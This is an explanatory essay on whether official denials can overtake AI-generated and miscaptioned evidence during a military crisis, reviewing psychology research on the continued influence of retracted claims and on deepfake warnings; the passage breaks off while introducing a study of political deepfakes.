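# Can official corrections catch up with fabricated evidence during a military crisis?

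## What it means for a correction to catch up

Governments at war have long had to deny false reports of sunken ships and dead leaders. An *official correction* is a statement by a government, military or international body that a claim or piece of evidence is false. There is now much more to deny because anyone with a phone can make *synthetic evidence*, meaning video, images, audio or documents that someone has produced or altered with AI and presents as a record of real events. PolitiFact (2025) reported that Emmanuelle Saliba of the forensics company Get Real Labs described the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025 as the first conflict with generative AI "at scale". The Iran war of 2026 also produced a large amount of synthetic evidence. Psychologists have studied corrections for about thirty years, mostly using invented stories about events such as warehouse fires. Much of what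 is known about how likely a wartime denial is to work comes from that research.

Suppose two hostile navies are shadowing each other in a narrow strait. At 2 p.m. a clip appears online that shows one side's aircraft carrier on fire. Ten million people have watched it by 4 p.m., when the carrier's navy announces that the ship is undamaged. Whether the announcement catches up with the clip depends on which of four things "catching up" means.

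One measure is *correction reach*, the share of the people who saw a fake who also see its correction. If three million of the ten million people who saw the clip later come across the denial, correction reach is 30 per cent. Another five million people may read the denial without having seen the clip, but they don't count, because the navy has corrected nothing for them and may have introduced them to the rumour.

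Catching up can also mean that people accept the correction. Some of the three million will not believe the navy, and their doubt may be reasonable, because a navy that had lost a carrier would have good reason to hide it for a few hours.

Influence on judgement is harder to see. A viewer may accept that the carrier is undamaged but, the next day, still judge the other country to be as dangerous as if its missiles had hit the ship. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, the tendency of a retracted claim to keep shaping people's reasoning even when they accept the retraction.

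A correction can also catch up by reaching a particular person before that person takes a step that nobody can undo. Suppose that at twenty past three, forty minutes before the announcement, the captain of a patrol boat on the other side has seen the clip, expects reprisals, and fires on an approaching helicopter. Everyone may later read the denial and believe it, but it has still come too late. One call to the patrol boat's headquarters at three o'clock would have been enough, even if ten million people went on believing in the fire. (The carrier's own navy is the one party that the clip can hardly fool, since it can radio the ship.) Some steps are also harder to undo than they look. A government can cancel a mobilisation order, but its opponent has already seen the order and may have responded to it.

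### What there is to correct

Synthetic evidence is only one source of false pictures in a war. Two weeks into the 2026 war, *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, described AI-generated images of US soldiers whom Iran had supposedly captured. Some still carried the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, in the corner. Fakes can also imitate satellite images, and DW's *Fact check* (2026) dealt with manipulated and AI-generated examples from the same war.

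Old footage can mislead with just a new caption, without any AI. Tuquero describes a video of a large explosion that X users linked to the Iran war, but it shows the 2015 blast at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China. Weyand (2026), in *These videos don't show US strikes in Iran and counterattacks*, found a video of the same disaster with the caption "THIS IS TEL AVIV". The same clip can also be reused for different claims. PolitiFact (2026) traced a video of a supposed American strike on an Iranian ship to a collision of two oil tankers in June 2025. Other users had already presented that video as an American tanker hit by Iran.

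Video-game footage is a third common source of fabricated evidence. A clip that seemed to show an American warship shooting down an Iranian jet drew more than seven million views on X. The governor of Texas shared it with the words "Bye bye", then deleted the post. The clip came from the combat game War Thunder, according to PC Gamer's *A War Thunder clip shared on social media* (2026). The warship was the USS Tennessee, which the US Navy decommissioned in 1947, and the jet was apparently a German rocket plane from the Second World War.

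Staged scenes are rarer and more disturbing. On 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, separatist officials in Donetsk announced that a roadside bomb had killed three people, and Russian media filmed the burned bodies. Experts cited in *‘Exploiting Cadavers’ and ‘Faked IEDs’* (2022), by the open-source investigative group Bellingcat, concluded that someone had planted corpses in the car. An explosives specialist thought the holes in the bodywork looked like bullet holes, and a forensic pathologist recognised the cuts in one skull as those of an autopsy. Bellingcat published this on 28 February, four days after the irreversible step of the invasion. An earlier correction would probably not have stopped it, since the side that benefited from the scene was preparing to attack.

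*Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) found that real images presented with the wrong time, place, person or event were strongly over-represented in posts about conflict. The study covered 26,979 posts with images, dated between January 2021 and January 2026, to which X users had attached corrective notes. It separated these mismatched images from fake ones, meaning those that were AI-generated, forged or staged. An AI model did the sorting, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, they judged about 79 per cent of its labels correct, but only three of eight for staged images. The data stop a month before the Iran war, so the mix may have shifted since.

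In practice the types overlap. Weyand describes a compilation of four clips of attacks on Iranian bases, of which three showed signs of AI and one was real footage from June 2025. A photograph of a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet is a harder case. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found in it SynthID, the invisible watermark of Google's AI tools, and the pilot seems to have four fingers on each hand. Yet a video and satellite imagery indicate that the scene took place. An official would be right to call the picture AI-made but wrong to deny the event.

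All of these call for the same correction, because viewers want to know whether the event happened, but the available proof differs. A checker can find the original of an old clip with a reverse-image search, and a game's maker can recognise its own footage. A wholly synthetic clip has no original, so the checker must argue from flaws in the picture or from the condition of the real ship. Tal Hagin, an analyst who collects such fakes, told Tuquero that even experienced experts find the flaws harder to spot. A staged scene is filmed with real objects, so software that looks for traces of AI will find nothing, and the checker needs a pathologist.

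### The forms a correction takes

The quickest correction is a bare denial, in which a spokesperson says only that the claim is false. The Pentagon could do this when Iran claimed to have struck the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Psychologists call such a statement a *retraction*.

In a *refutation* the spokesperson also explains why the claim is false or what really happened. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, a paper on how false beliefs outlive their correction, reports that refutations work better than simple retractions and recommends offering an alternative explanation that explains as much as the false one. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, told some readers that a false report came from a lie and others that it came from an honest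 mistake. Neither version worked better than a plain correction. On that evidence, a navy gains little by adding that the enemy made the clip, but this is a different kind of explanation from saying what the clip really shows or where the ship is.

Proof that the person or ship is unharmed can show that the reported event didn't happen without addressing the fake. In the invented case, the navy could put a television crew on the carrier's deck. This can persuade people who distrust the navy's word, but it takes time to arrange and may reveal a position the navy wants to keep secret.

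Third-party verification comes from someone with less of a stake. AFP investigated the War Thunder clip, and a spokesman for Gaijin Entertainment, which makes the game, told the agency that it looked like the company's footage. Gaijin gave the British fact-checker Full Fact similar confirmation about another clip that spread in June 2026, for *Clip of fighter jet being shot down is from video game*. News agencies and game companies don't issue official corrections in the sense used here, but officials often rely on such verification or wait for it.

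A platform label appears on the post itself, so it can reach people who see the post after the label goes up. On X, these labels are mostly community notes, which users write and other users rate. A label can correctly identify footage as fake but give the wrong source. PC Gamer (2026) described footage of a supposed American air attack on Iran that community notes attributed to the game War Thunder, when it came from another game, Arma 3.

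### Measuring what the fake leaves behind

Experimenters can test acceptance and influence on judgement directly. In the standard design, they randomly assign participants to three groups. One group never sees the false claim, a second sees only the claim, and a third sees the claim and then the correction. All three then answer the same questions.

The never-exposed group must differ from the others only in not having seen the fake. In *Did he or didn't he*, a study of how people judge a man called John, participants read 27 statements about his behaviour. For some, one statement said he had an affair with his best friend's wife, which the experimenters later retracted for one group and let stand for another. The comparison group read a neutral statement instead, so every list was the same length.

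With three groups one can calculate *residual influence*, the share of the fake's original effect that remains after correction:

residual influence = (corrected − never exposed) / (uncorrected − never exposed)

Suppose researchers ask people to rate their support for a retaliatory strike from 0 to 100. Those who never saw the burning carrier average 40, those who saw it without a correction average 60, and those who saw both it and the denial average 45. The clip raised support by 20 points, and 5 of those remained after the denial, so residual influence is 25 per cent. A figure of zero means the correction worked fully, and 100 per cent means it did nothing. The figure can fall below zero if people who saw the denial end up less supportive of a strike than those who never saw the fake, or rise above 100 per cent if the correction backfires. It becomes erratic when the fake barely changed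 support, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

Without a group that never saw the clip, a fall in support from 60 to 45 after the correction doesn't show how much of the clip's effect remains. If people who never saw it would have averaged 45, the correction worked completely. If they would have averaged 30, half of the effect remains. This group matters more than usual in a crisis, because many people favour retaliation or expect war for reasons unrelated to the fake clip.

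Connor Desai and Reimers had participants read short news posts about a warehouse fire, one of which blamed carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders, and counted how often participants' later answers mentioned that cause. People who saw no correction mentioned it about 2.9 times as often as people who saw a plain one. The study had no group that never read the claim, so the researchers hesitated to say that the correction had failed to remove its influence entirely. If people who had never read about the cylinders would never mention them, about 34 per cent of the claim's influence survived the correction. If they would sometimes mention them anyway, the figure is lower, so 34 per cent is a ceiling. The researchers thought such spontaneous mentions unlikely, which suggests that the true figure is not far below it. The same calculation for a second story, about a van crash, gives only about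 5 per cent, so a study of one story is a poor guide to corrections in general.

Experiments that include a baseline without the false claim often find that some reliance on the claim remains after a correction. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, the same people went through every condition with different stories. Retractions reduced reliance on the false claim, but reliance stayed higher than in stories that never contained one.

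Researchers have also disagreed publicly about the choice of baseline. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) by the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín put the average effect of debunking scientific misinformation at 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attributed the null result to the pooling of two different comparisons, corrected against uncorrected and corrected against never exposed, the second with its sign reversed. In an experiment with all three groups, a pooled score of zero would mean that the correction removed half of the misinformation's effect, leaving a residual influence of one half. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the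 pooling, but they also reported a clearly positive effect of 0.39 for corrected against uncorrected alone. To compute a ratio, they would have needed both comparisons from the same experiment, and only 28 per cent of the experiments supplied both.

*Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis by Chan and others, puts the effect of a false claim at 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, the effect of correcting it at 1.14 to 1.33, and the effect that persists after correction at 0.75 to 1.06. Dividing the persisting effect by the original gives a residual influence of 24 to 44 per cent. Subtracting the correction's effect from the original, then dividing by the original, gives 45 to 63 per cent. The two methods would agree within one experiment, but the meta-analysis draws its comparisons from different experiments. The results suggest that a substantial part of the false claim's effect survives correction,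 though the exact share is uncertain.

Residual influence also describes only people who saw the correction, since everyone in a laboratory's corrected group sees it. Outside the laboratory, the remaining effect depends on reach as well, meaning the share of the audience that sees the correction. If viewers who miss the correction keep the full effect, the share of the effect left across the whole audience is 1 − reach × (1 − residual influence). For the burning carrier, with a reach of 30 per cent and a residual influence of 25 per cent, about 78 per cent of the effect remains.

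## Why people keep using a claim after it is retracted

The 25 per cent residual influence for the burning carrier was an invented figure. In practice, a claim often keeps more of its influence than that after a correction, and psychologists have argued for decades about why it keeps any. Much of the debate centres on one story about a fire in a stationery warehouse.

### The warehouse fire

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used the story in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan later adapted it. It is a series of short messages, printed in full in their 1993 paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. An alarm call comes in at 8.58 p.m. Early the next morning, the fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire, and a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later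 messages describe thick, oily smoke, several explosions, and two firefighters in hospital after breathing toxic fumes. The investigator then writes that the closet had been empty before the fire.

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave the story to 64 students in a booklet, one message to a page, and told them not to turn back. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Afterwards the students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts and ten for inferences, such as why the fire was particularly intense or why an insurer might refuse a claim. Students can answer the inference questions without mentioning paint or gas, so a student who has fully taken in the second message should blame paint or gas no more often than the control group does.

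The students who received the correction gave an average of 3.5 answers that fitted carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 1.3 in the control group. Yet every student who received the correction recalled it when asked.

One possible reason is that people draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives and then cannot find and undo them all. To test this, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave some students the correction on the next page, before any mention of smoke, explosions or fumes. These students did no better, with 4.0 answers that relied on the paint and gas, presumably because they used the claim after reading that there were none. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* presents this result as evidence against the older theory that the problem is entirely one of editing earlier conclusions.

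That experiment had no uncorrected group, so it gives no figure for residual influence, but their 1993 paper does. Students who read about the paint and gas without a correction gave 3.88 matching answers on average, corrected students gave 3.40, and students who read only that a shop across the street sold such things gave 1.13. Residual influence comes to about 83 per cent. Connor Desai and Reimers's figures for the same fire put it at 34 per cent at most, so results differ widely between studies even when the story is the same.

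### A gap where the cause was

Four in five of the students who read about the shop across the street could say what it sold, yet they rarely used that detail to explain the fire. Remembering the paint and gas wasn't enough, and mentioning them seems to have influenced people only when it helped explain something.

The *model-updating* account holds that readers build a mental picture of an event in which each part helps explain the others. If a correction removes the cause of a fire, readers can no longer explain the oily smoke and explosions, so they keep a complete but wrong picture rather than accept a correct but incomplete one. If this account is right, a correction should work much better when it supplies another cause.

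Johnson and Seifert tested this with 81 students. Some read only that the closet had been empty. Others also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which pointed to arson.

| What the students read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
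| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

With the arson-only students as the baseline, residual influence is about 92 per cent after the bare denial and 23 per cent after the denial with an alternative. This baseline suits the bare denial less well, because evidence of arson may itself have drawn answers away from the paint. But the bare denial lowered the score by less than 0.2 answers, so any plausible baseline gives a high figure. The last column shows that students who had an alternative still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as everyone else who had read of them, although they based fewer conclusions on them.

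For three decades the evidence for this account was indirect, because nobody had looked at readers' mental picture itself. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to do so in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down after workers found dead fish, that a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water, and then that no evidence incriminated the company. During the report, the researchers asked open questions about what readers thought was going on, once after the accusation and once after its retraction. The more readers still relied on the chemicals in their answers after the retraction, the more they agreed with the accusation at the end.

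The experiment also varied whether each statement came from a journalist or a less credible blogger, and whether readers learned the source before or after the statement. Credibility mattered only when readers knew the source beforehand. In that case, a credible accuser made the accusation harder to remove, entirely by affecting readers' mental picture. A credible retractor made it easier to remove, partly by changing that picture. Readers who learned the source afterwards didn't use it in their final judgement, even though they knew it by then.

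This is the best evidence so far that much of the damage happens while people take in the story. But the researchers inferred people's mental picture of the event from their answers about it, then asked them to judge the same event, so the two measures are closely related and would probably correlate under almost any theory. Hey and colleagues also report some effects that model updating alone could not explain.

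*Did he or didn't he* tested whether a retracted accusation of an affair still affected people's impressions of a man called John. It did in only one of three experiments. This fits the idea that people keep using a retracted claim when it explains something, since John's other habits hardly needed an affair to explain them. But adding a visit to a marriage therapist, which the affair would explain, didn't reliably bring the effect back. The paper also describes an earlier study in which a corrected story about a politician's donations from a convicted felon still hurt the politician, but only among supporters of the other party. A hostile navy is more like that politician than like John, so a retracted accusation against it may keep its influence.

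### A claim recalled without its correction

People may remember both the claim and its correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but remembering that it was false takes effort, and that effort fails under pressure. In *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, Lee and Albarracín (2025) describe a version of this in which people remember the claim with a "not" attached and lose the "not" over time.

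The students remembered the correction very well when a question asked for it, but they may not have thought of it when the question was about toxic fumes. On this *retrieval-failure* account, a claim's influence should grow with its familiarity and with poorer memory for the retraction, and Hey and colleagues cite earlier findings that it does. Their own results count against the account as the whole explanation, since what readers learned between the retraction and the final judgement should have affected what they retrieved. But that experiment took place in one sitting, and failures of recall could matter more over days, as memory of corrections fades.

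Eye movements give some idea of how people process a correction as they read it. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eyes of 74 students as they read pairs of short news articles. The second article either left the reported cause unchanged, gave a new cause without comment, or reminded readers of the original cause before replacing it. Readers put more effort into passages that contradicted the earlier cause, so they weren't simply skimming past the correction. Reminders sped up their reading, which the researchers take as a sign that seeing the old cause again made the new one easier to take in. Proficient readers were better at discarding the false cause. These findings are consistent with both accounts, which Hey and colleagues regard as compatible.

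### Retracted news from the Iraq War

Some people may keep using a claim because they doubt the retraction, which would be quite reasonable in the warehouse story. The investigator reverses an earlier message without saying why, and there were oily smoke and explosions in a building that supposedly held paper, envelopes, pencils and photocopiers. Part of what looks like a failure of memory in these experiments may be a sensible guess that the first report was right.

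War makes such doubts stronger, and one study measured them during the invasion of Iraq. In *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation*, Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues (2005) questioned 872 people at universities in the United States, Australia and Germany between mid-April and early May 2003, as the invasion was ending. The United States and Australia had taken part in it, and Germany had opposed it. The questionnaire listed twelve events: four that were true, four that had appeared as fact before officials or the media corrected them, and four that the researchers had made up. The corrected events included the surrender of an entire Iraqi division and the execution of allied prisoners of war. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, had made the execution claim on 27 March, and British defence officials substantially qualified it the next day.

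Participants rated from 0 to 4 whether they had heard of each event and whether it was true, with 2 meaning unsure. On later pages they rated how certain they were that someone had retracted it. Among people who remembered a corrected event and knew about its correction, the 50 Germans rated the events as more likely false than true. The 29 Australians gave similar ratings, but the group was too small to distinguish those ratings from "unsure". The 62 Americans rated the events as true, by a wide margin. Across the whole sample, greater certainty about a retraction went with lower belief among Germans and Australians but made practically no difference among Americans.

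Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute the gap to suspicion. They asked people how important various reasons for the war had been, and treated a low rating for destroying weapons of mass destruction as a sign of suspicion about its motives. Americans rated that reason at 3.14 out of 4, Australians at 2.38 and Germans at 1.96. Across the three samples combined, knowing about a retraction lowered belief only among suspicious people. Adding nationality modestly improved the prediction, so suspicion explains most of the pattern but perhaps not all of it. Lewandowsky later told the University of Western Australia's news service (2007) that sceptics of any nationality could update their memories, but that there were fewer of them in the United States.

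The participants also had to say whether anyone had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. News reports of possible finds had usually called them tentative, and a denial had always followed. Even so, 34 per cent of the Americans, 17 per cent of the Australians and 5 per cent of the Germans falsely remembered a discovery. University samples may not represent whole countries, but *Misinformation and the war on terror* cites polls in which 20 to 40 per cent of American respondents still believed in the weapons up to a year after the invasion.

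Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be suspicious, and a single question about the war's purpose is a weak measure of suspicion. People who accepted the official reason may have differed from sceptics in many other ways, including which news they watched. Still, the result fits the idea of a gap, because someone who thinks a story served to sell the war already has an explanation for why it was in the news and can drop it without leaving a gap. Lewandowsky and colleagues point to mock jurors who ignored inadmissible evidence once they suspected that someone had introduced it to manipulate them. Connor Desai and Reimers, however, found no benefit from telling readers that a false report was a lie. Perhaps suspicion helps more when people already have it than when one line of a correction prompts it.

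In a crisis, the people most likely to keep believing a retracted atrocity story are those who already accept the case for war, and they are also the most likely to press for a response. The public may also doubt the correction if it distrusts the navy that issues it.

### How much survives

Pooled estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after a correction vary widely. *Debunking* is at the high end, with 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations and barely distinguishable from zero. For science claims, *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, used Chan and Albarracín's data to calculate a remaining influence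 of 0.39 standard deviations. Simmons advised readers not to cite that number, because an average over such different studies describes none of them.

That advice seems right for the size of the effect. The evidence that the effect exists is stronger, since all three estimates show some of it remaining after a retraction. Publication habits probably also inflate the figures. Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish failed corrections, while those who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persisted.

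Corrections also look more effective in experiments that use invented claims. In Walter and Murphy (2018), *How to unring the bell*, a meta-analysis of 65 attempts at correction, the correlation between receiving a correction and believing the claim less was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up and 0.14 for claims already circulating in the world. It was also weaker for political claims (0.15) than for health claims (0.27). Wartime rumours are political and circulate outside the laboratory, so the lower figures are the safer guide.

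The meta-analyses agree more on what helps. Walter and Murphy got their strongest results, 0.55, from appeals to coherence, meaning corrections that give people a consistent account. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, suited the audience's worldview, and came from the source of the false claim. They worked worse when that source was credible, when people had met the claim several times, or when time had passed before the correction. A viral clip from a respected news channel meets all three conditions within hours. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) likewise concludes that debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports that fact-checks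 and alternative explanations modestly reduce even belief in conspiracy theories.

Officials sometimes hesitate to deny a rumour for fear that repeating it will strengthen it, and repetition does make statements feel truer. But according to the survey experiments summarised in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, corrections almost never increase belief in the claim they correct. The reminder studies suggest this is because putting the old claim next to the new facts helps people notice the conflict, which seems to outweigh the small gain in familiarity. Wong and colleagues find little support for a backfire effect. Lee and Albarracín agree that it is uncommon but see a remaining risk when someone repeats a claim without clearly marking it as false, as a headline such as "Questions over carrier fire video" comes close to doing.

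### Explaining the smoke

Suppose the clip of the burning carrier really shows the USS Bonhomme Richard, a flat-decked amphibious assault ship that burned at its pier in San Diego in July 2020. "The ship was not hit" is the equivalent of "the closet was empty". It leaves viewers to explain the smoke they saw, and they may decide that the navy is hiding the damage. "This is the 2020 fire on another ship" explains the smoke and gives viewers something to check, which matters if they doubt the navy's word.

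Old footage with a false caption is the easiest kind of fake to refute, provided that someone finds the original. If a clip is fully synthetic, officials can explain that a computer made it, but they can't point to a different event that it really shows.

A good replacement explanation also has to account for whatever else the clip seemed to explain. If the carrier had stopped answering civilian radio calls that afternoon and helicopters were circling it, people will have linked both facts to the fire. The navy should add that it was running a drill, if that is true. Partial denials can also mislead. Lee and Albarracín describe an *implied truth effect*, in which people assume that the uncorrected parts of a story are accurate. If the navy says that the carrier is undamaged but doesn't mention missiles, readers may conclude that the enemy fired and missed.

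They also point out that attitudes and intentions can persist after the beliefs that produced them are corrected. Corrections work especially poorly on people who have worked out reasons for a claim. Lee and Albarracín describe an experiment in which participants read case studies suggesting that people who like taking risks make good firefighters. Participants kept believing this after learning that the researchers had invented the cases, particularly if they had first had to explain the connection. *Debunking* reports the same pattern across its studies. A television panel that spends an hour explaining how a missile got through the carrier's defences is also working out reasons for a claim, as is a military staff that has to brief its commander on the same question.

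Finding the original footage takes time, which a navy may not have. It can issue a bare denial at once and add the explanation when it has one. The denial may be all that matters to the patrol-boat captain. For everyone else, a fast denial may not be enough, since the students kept using a retracted claim even when they read the correction on the very next page.

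## What viewers believe after being told a video is fake

The students in the warehouse experiment read about paint and gas in a booklet. People in a war mostly see fakes as pictures and video, which may be harder to disregard than text. Psychologists have started to test this with *deepfakes*, videos in which AI makes people appear to say or do things they never did. Most of the early tests can't show how much of a fake's influence remains after a warning, because they included nobody who hadn't seen the deepfake. They only compared viewers who were warned with viewers who weren't. Most also used satirical clips that participants might already have seen online.

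Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three preregistered experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data.

### A confession in a bar

In the first two experiments, American participants read a short introduction to John Carter, an invented local government official, and then watched a one-minute clip. Carter sits in a bar, apparently unaware of the camera, and admits to taking a bribe. The researchers filmed a real version with an actor and made a deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. For a control, they covered the incriminating words with noise from a slot machine.

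Some participants read a warning before the clip. The specific warning stated that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while the generic one only asked people to be aware that deepfakes exist. Afterwards everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero meaning "impossible to say". Zero is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a clip they know to be fake. Participants used the same scale to rate whether the video was a deepfake, and they explained their answers in their own words.

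The second experiment, with 275 people in April 2023, included an unwarned group and a control group, so residual influence can be calculated.

| What people watched | Guilt rating | Called Carter guilty because of the video | "Is it a deepfake?" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, confession inaudible | −0.29 | 10.4% | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 | 62.5% | 0.18 |
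| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.88 |

The unwarned deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control. With the specific warning, the deepfake still raised it by 0.91 points, a residual influence of about 37 per cent (0.91 / 2.43). The same calculation on the third column, the share of people who called Carter guilty and cited the video, gives 48 per cent. These groups had only 34 to 48 members each, and the significance tests imply that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent.

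The other two experiments each lack one of the groups that the formula needs, but they suggest a similar or somewhat higher figure. The first, with 175 people, had no unwarned group. Warned viewers of the deepfake gave Carter a score of 0.87, and the control group gave him −0.40. If we use the unwarned score from the second experiment, which showed the same clip, residual influence is about 50 per cent. Warned viewers also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

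The third experiment took place in September 2024 with 223 people in Britain, and its deepfake came from a generative video tool instead of a face swap. An invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed that someone had seen her eating a burger. There was no control group, but if people who had never seen the clip would have answered "impossible to say", about half of its effect survived the specific warning. (This takes the real, unwarned confession, which scored 2.00, as the full effect, since ratings of the real and fake versions didn't differ reliably.)

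The generic warning didn't make people any more likely to think the clip was a deepfake, yet it lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the rating for the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. People seem to have become warier of video in general, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings for that reason.

### Believing the warning and still using the video

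Of those who read the specific warning before watching the deepfake, 69 per cent in the first experiment, 82 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third rated the clip as fake. The video still influenced viewers who thought it was fake. In the second experiment, 47 people read either of the two warnings, watched the deepfake and said they thought it was one. They gave Carter an average of 0.43, which leaves about 30 per cent of the effect seen in unwarned viewers, and 21 of them called him guilty because of what they had seen in the video. In the first experiment, the viewers who thought the clip was fake gave him 0.87, the same average as the whole warned group.

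One viewer in the first experiment reasoned as one would hope, answering that he couldn't say "based on a fake video". But only 10 of the 75 warned viewers gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say".

Clark and Lewandowsky raise an objection to their own result. Carter is fictional and exists only in the deepfake, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge, as filmgoers find a character guilty of murder while knowing that nobody died. The researchers found no sign of this confusion in the written explanations, but they can't rule it out.

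The objection has some merit, because the participants had no other information. A real official has a record and colleagues, and can deny the story. The warning also stated only that the video was fake, not that Carter was innocent or where the money had gone. A refutation that supplied those details might reduce the remaining effect.

The timing of the warning, however, probably made it more effective than a later correction would be. Participants read it before the clip, so they could watch sceptically from the start and had no time to draw conclusions while believing the clip was real. The 37 per cent therefore applies to a label that is already in place when viewers arrive. Most official corrections come after millions of people have watched, and this experiment doesn't measure how well those work.

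When asked why they thought the clip was fake, viewers mentioned the video itself more often than the warning. In the second experiment, 20 of the 28 specifically warned viewers who judged the deepfake to be fake mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect, and 12 mentioned the warning. In the third, 24 of 30 mentioned the video and 6 the warning. Part of what looks like acceptance of a correction was people confirming for themselves that the video was fake, which requires visible flaws.

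The visible flaws that give away AI-generated video are disappearing. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people real footage and clips from three kinds of AI tool, including Google's video generator Veo 3. Viewers recognised as AI 79 per cent of the clips animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those generated from a text description. They also mistook about a third of the real footage for AI. Viewers who see nothing wrong with a clip have only the official's word that it is fake.

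People sometimes still misjudge a video after being told whether it is fake. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged whether videos were deepfakes, received feedback on each one, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63 to 68 per cent on one set of videos and from 60 to 68 per cent on another. About a fifth of all judgements were wrong both times, and 18 to 20 per cent of those that had been right at first became wrong. Some participants may have forgotten the feedback and others may have disagreed with it, but the experiment can't separate the two.

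### Discrediting the witness

Fabricated evidence in a crisis may show a person making an accusation, such as a supposed deserter who says his own side fired the missile. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), including Clark and Lewandowsky, tested a fake of this kind in two experiments. Each had 1,250 participants in Britain, about 250 per group, so the results are much firmer than those of the John Carter study.

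All participants read a briefing on a fictional hit-and-run crash, with statements from a witness, someone close to the injured woman, and local politician Christian Whittaker, who complained about the state of the road. The control group read nothing else. The rest watched a deepfake of a woman telling a podcast that she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. Before watching, half of them read a warning that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was probably untrue.

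This design answers part of the objection about John Carter. In the story, the crash happened and Whittaker exists whether or not the video is genuine, and the warning covered the accusation as well as the footage. The warning lowered guilt ratings in both experiments, but warned viewers' ratings stayed well above those of people who had never seen the video.

Spearing and colleagues also tested whether a warning works better when viewers have another reason to doubt the speaker. In the first experiment they gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent. They expected British participants to trust the Indian accent less, as earlier research on accents suggested. Instead, participants gave the Indian-accented version higher guilt ratings and thought it less likely to be fake. The researchers suspect that people hear the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent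 well. The evidence for this is tentative, but if they are right, foreign audiences, possibly including the opponent, would be poor judges of a fabricated recording of an officer.

The second experiment tested an open attack on the woman's credibility. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers gave lower guilt ratings when the socialite made the accusation, even without a warning. The warning lowered ratings considerably more for the doctor than for the socialite, possibly because the socialite had persuaded fewer people in the first place. Even together, the warning and the attack removed only about half of the effect that the doctor had without a warning.

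Spearing and colleagues attribute the remainder to a gap in people's account of the crash. The warning named no other driver, so people who drop Whittaker have nobody to put at the wheel. Discrediting the person in a deepfake is a strange remedy, since the real person never said the words, and they warn that it could harm someone innocent. It would also be no use to a navy facing a fake confession by its own admiral. The researchers didn't test discrediting whoever made the video, which a government would be more likely to try.

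### Fact-checks after the video

Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, tested deepfakes of real politicians, corrected them after viewing, and followed participants for several days. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in 2021. Some watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat in Congress, appear to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigrants. Petrova (2026) describes the study for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

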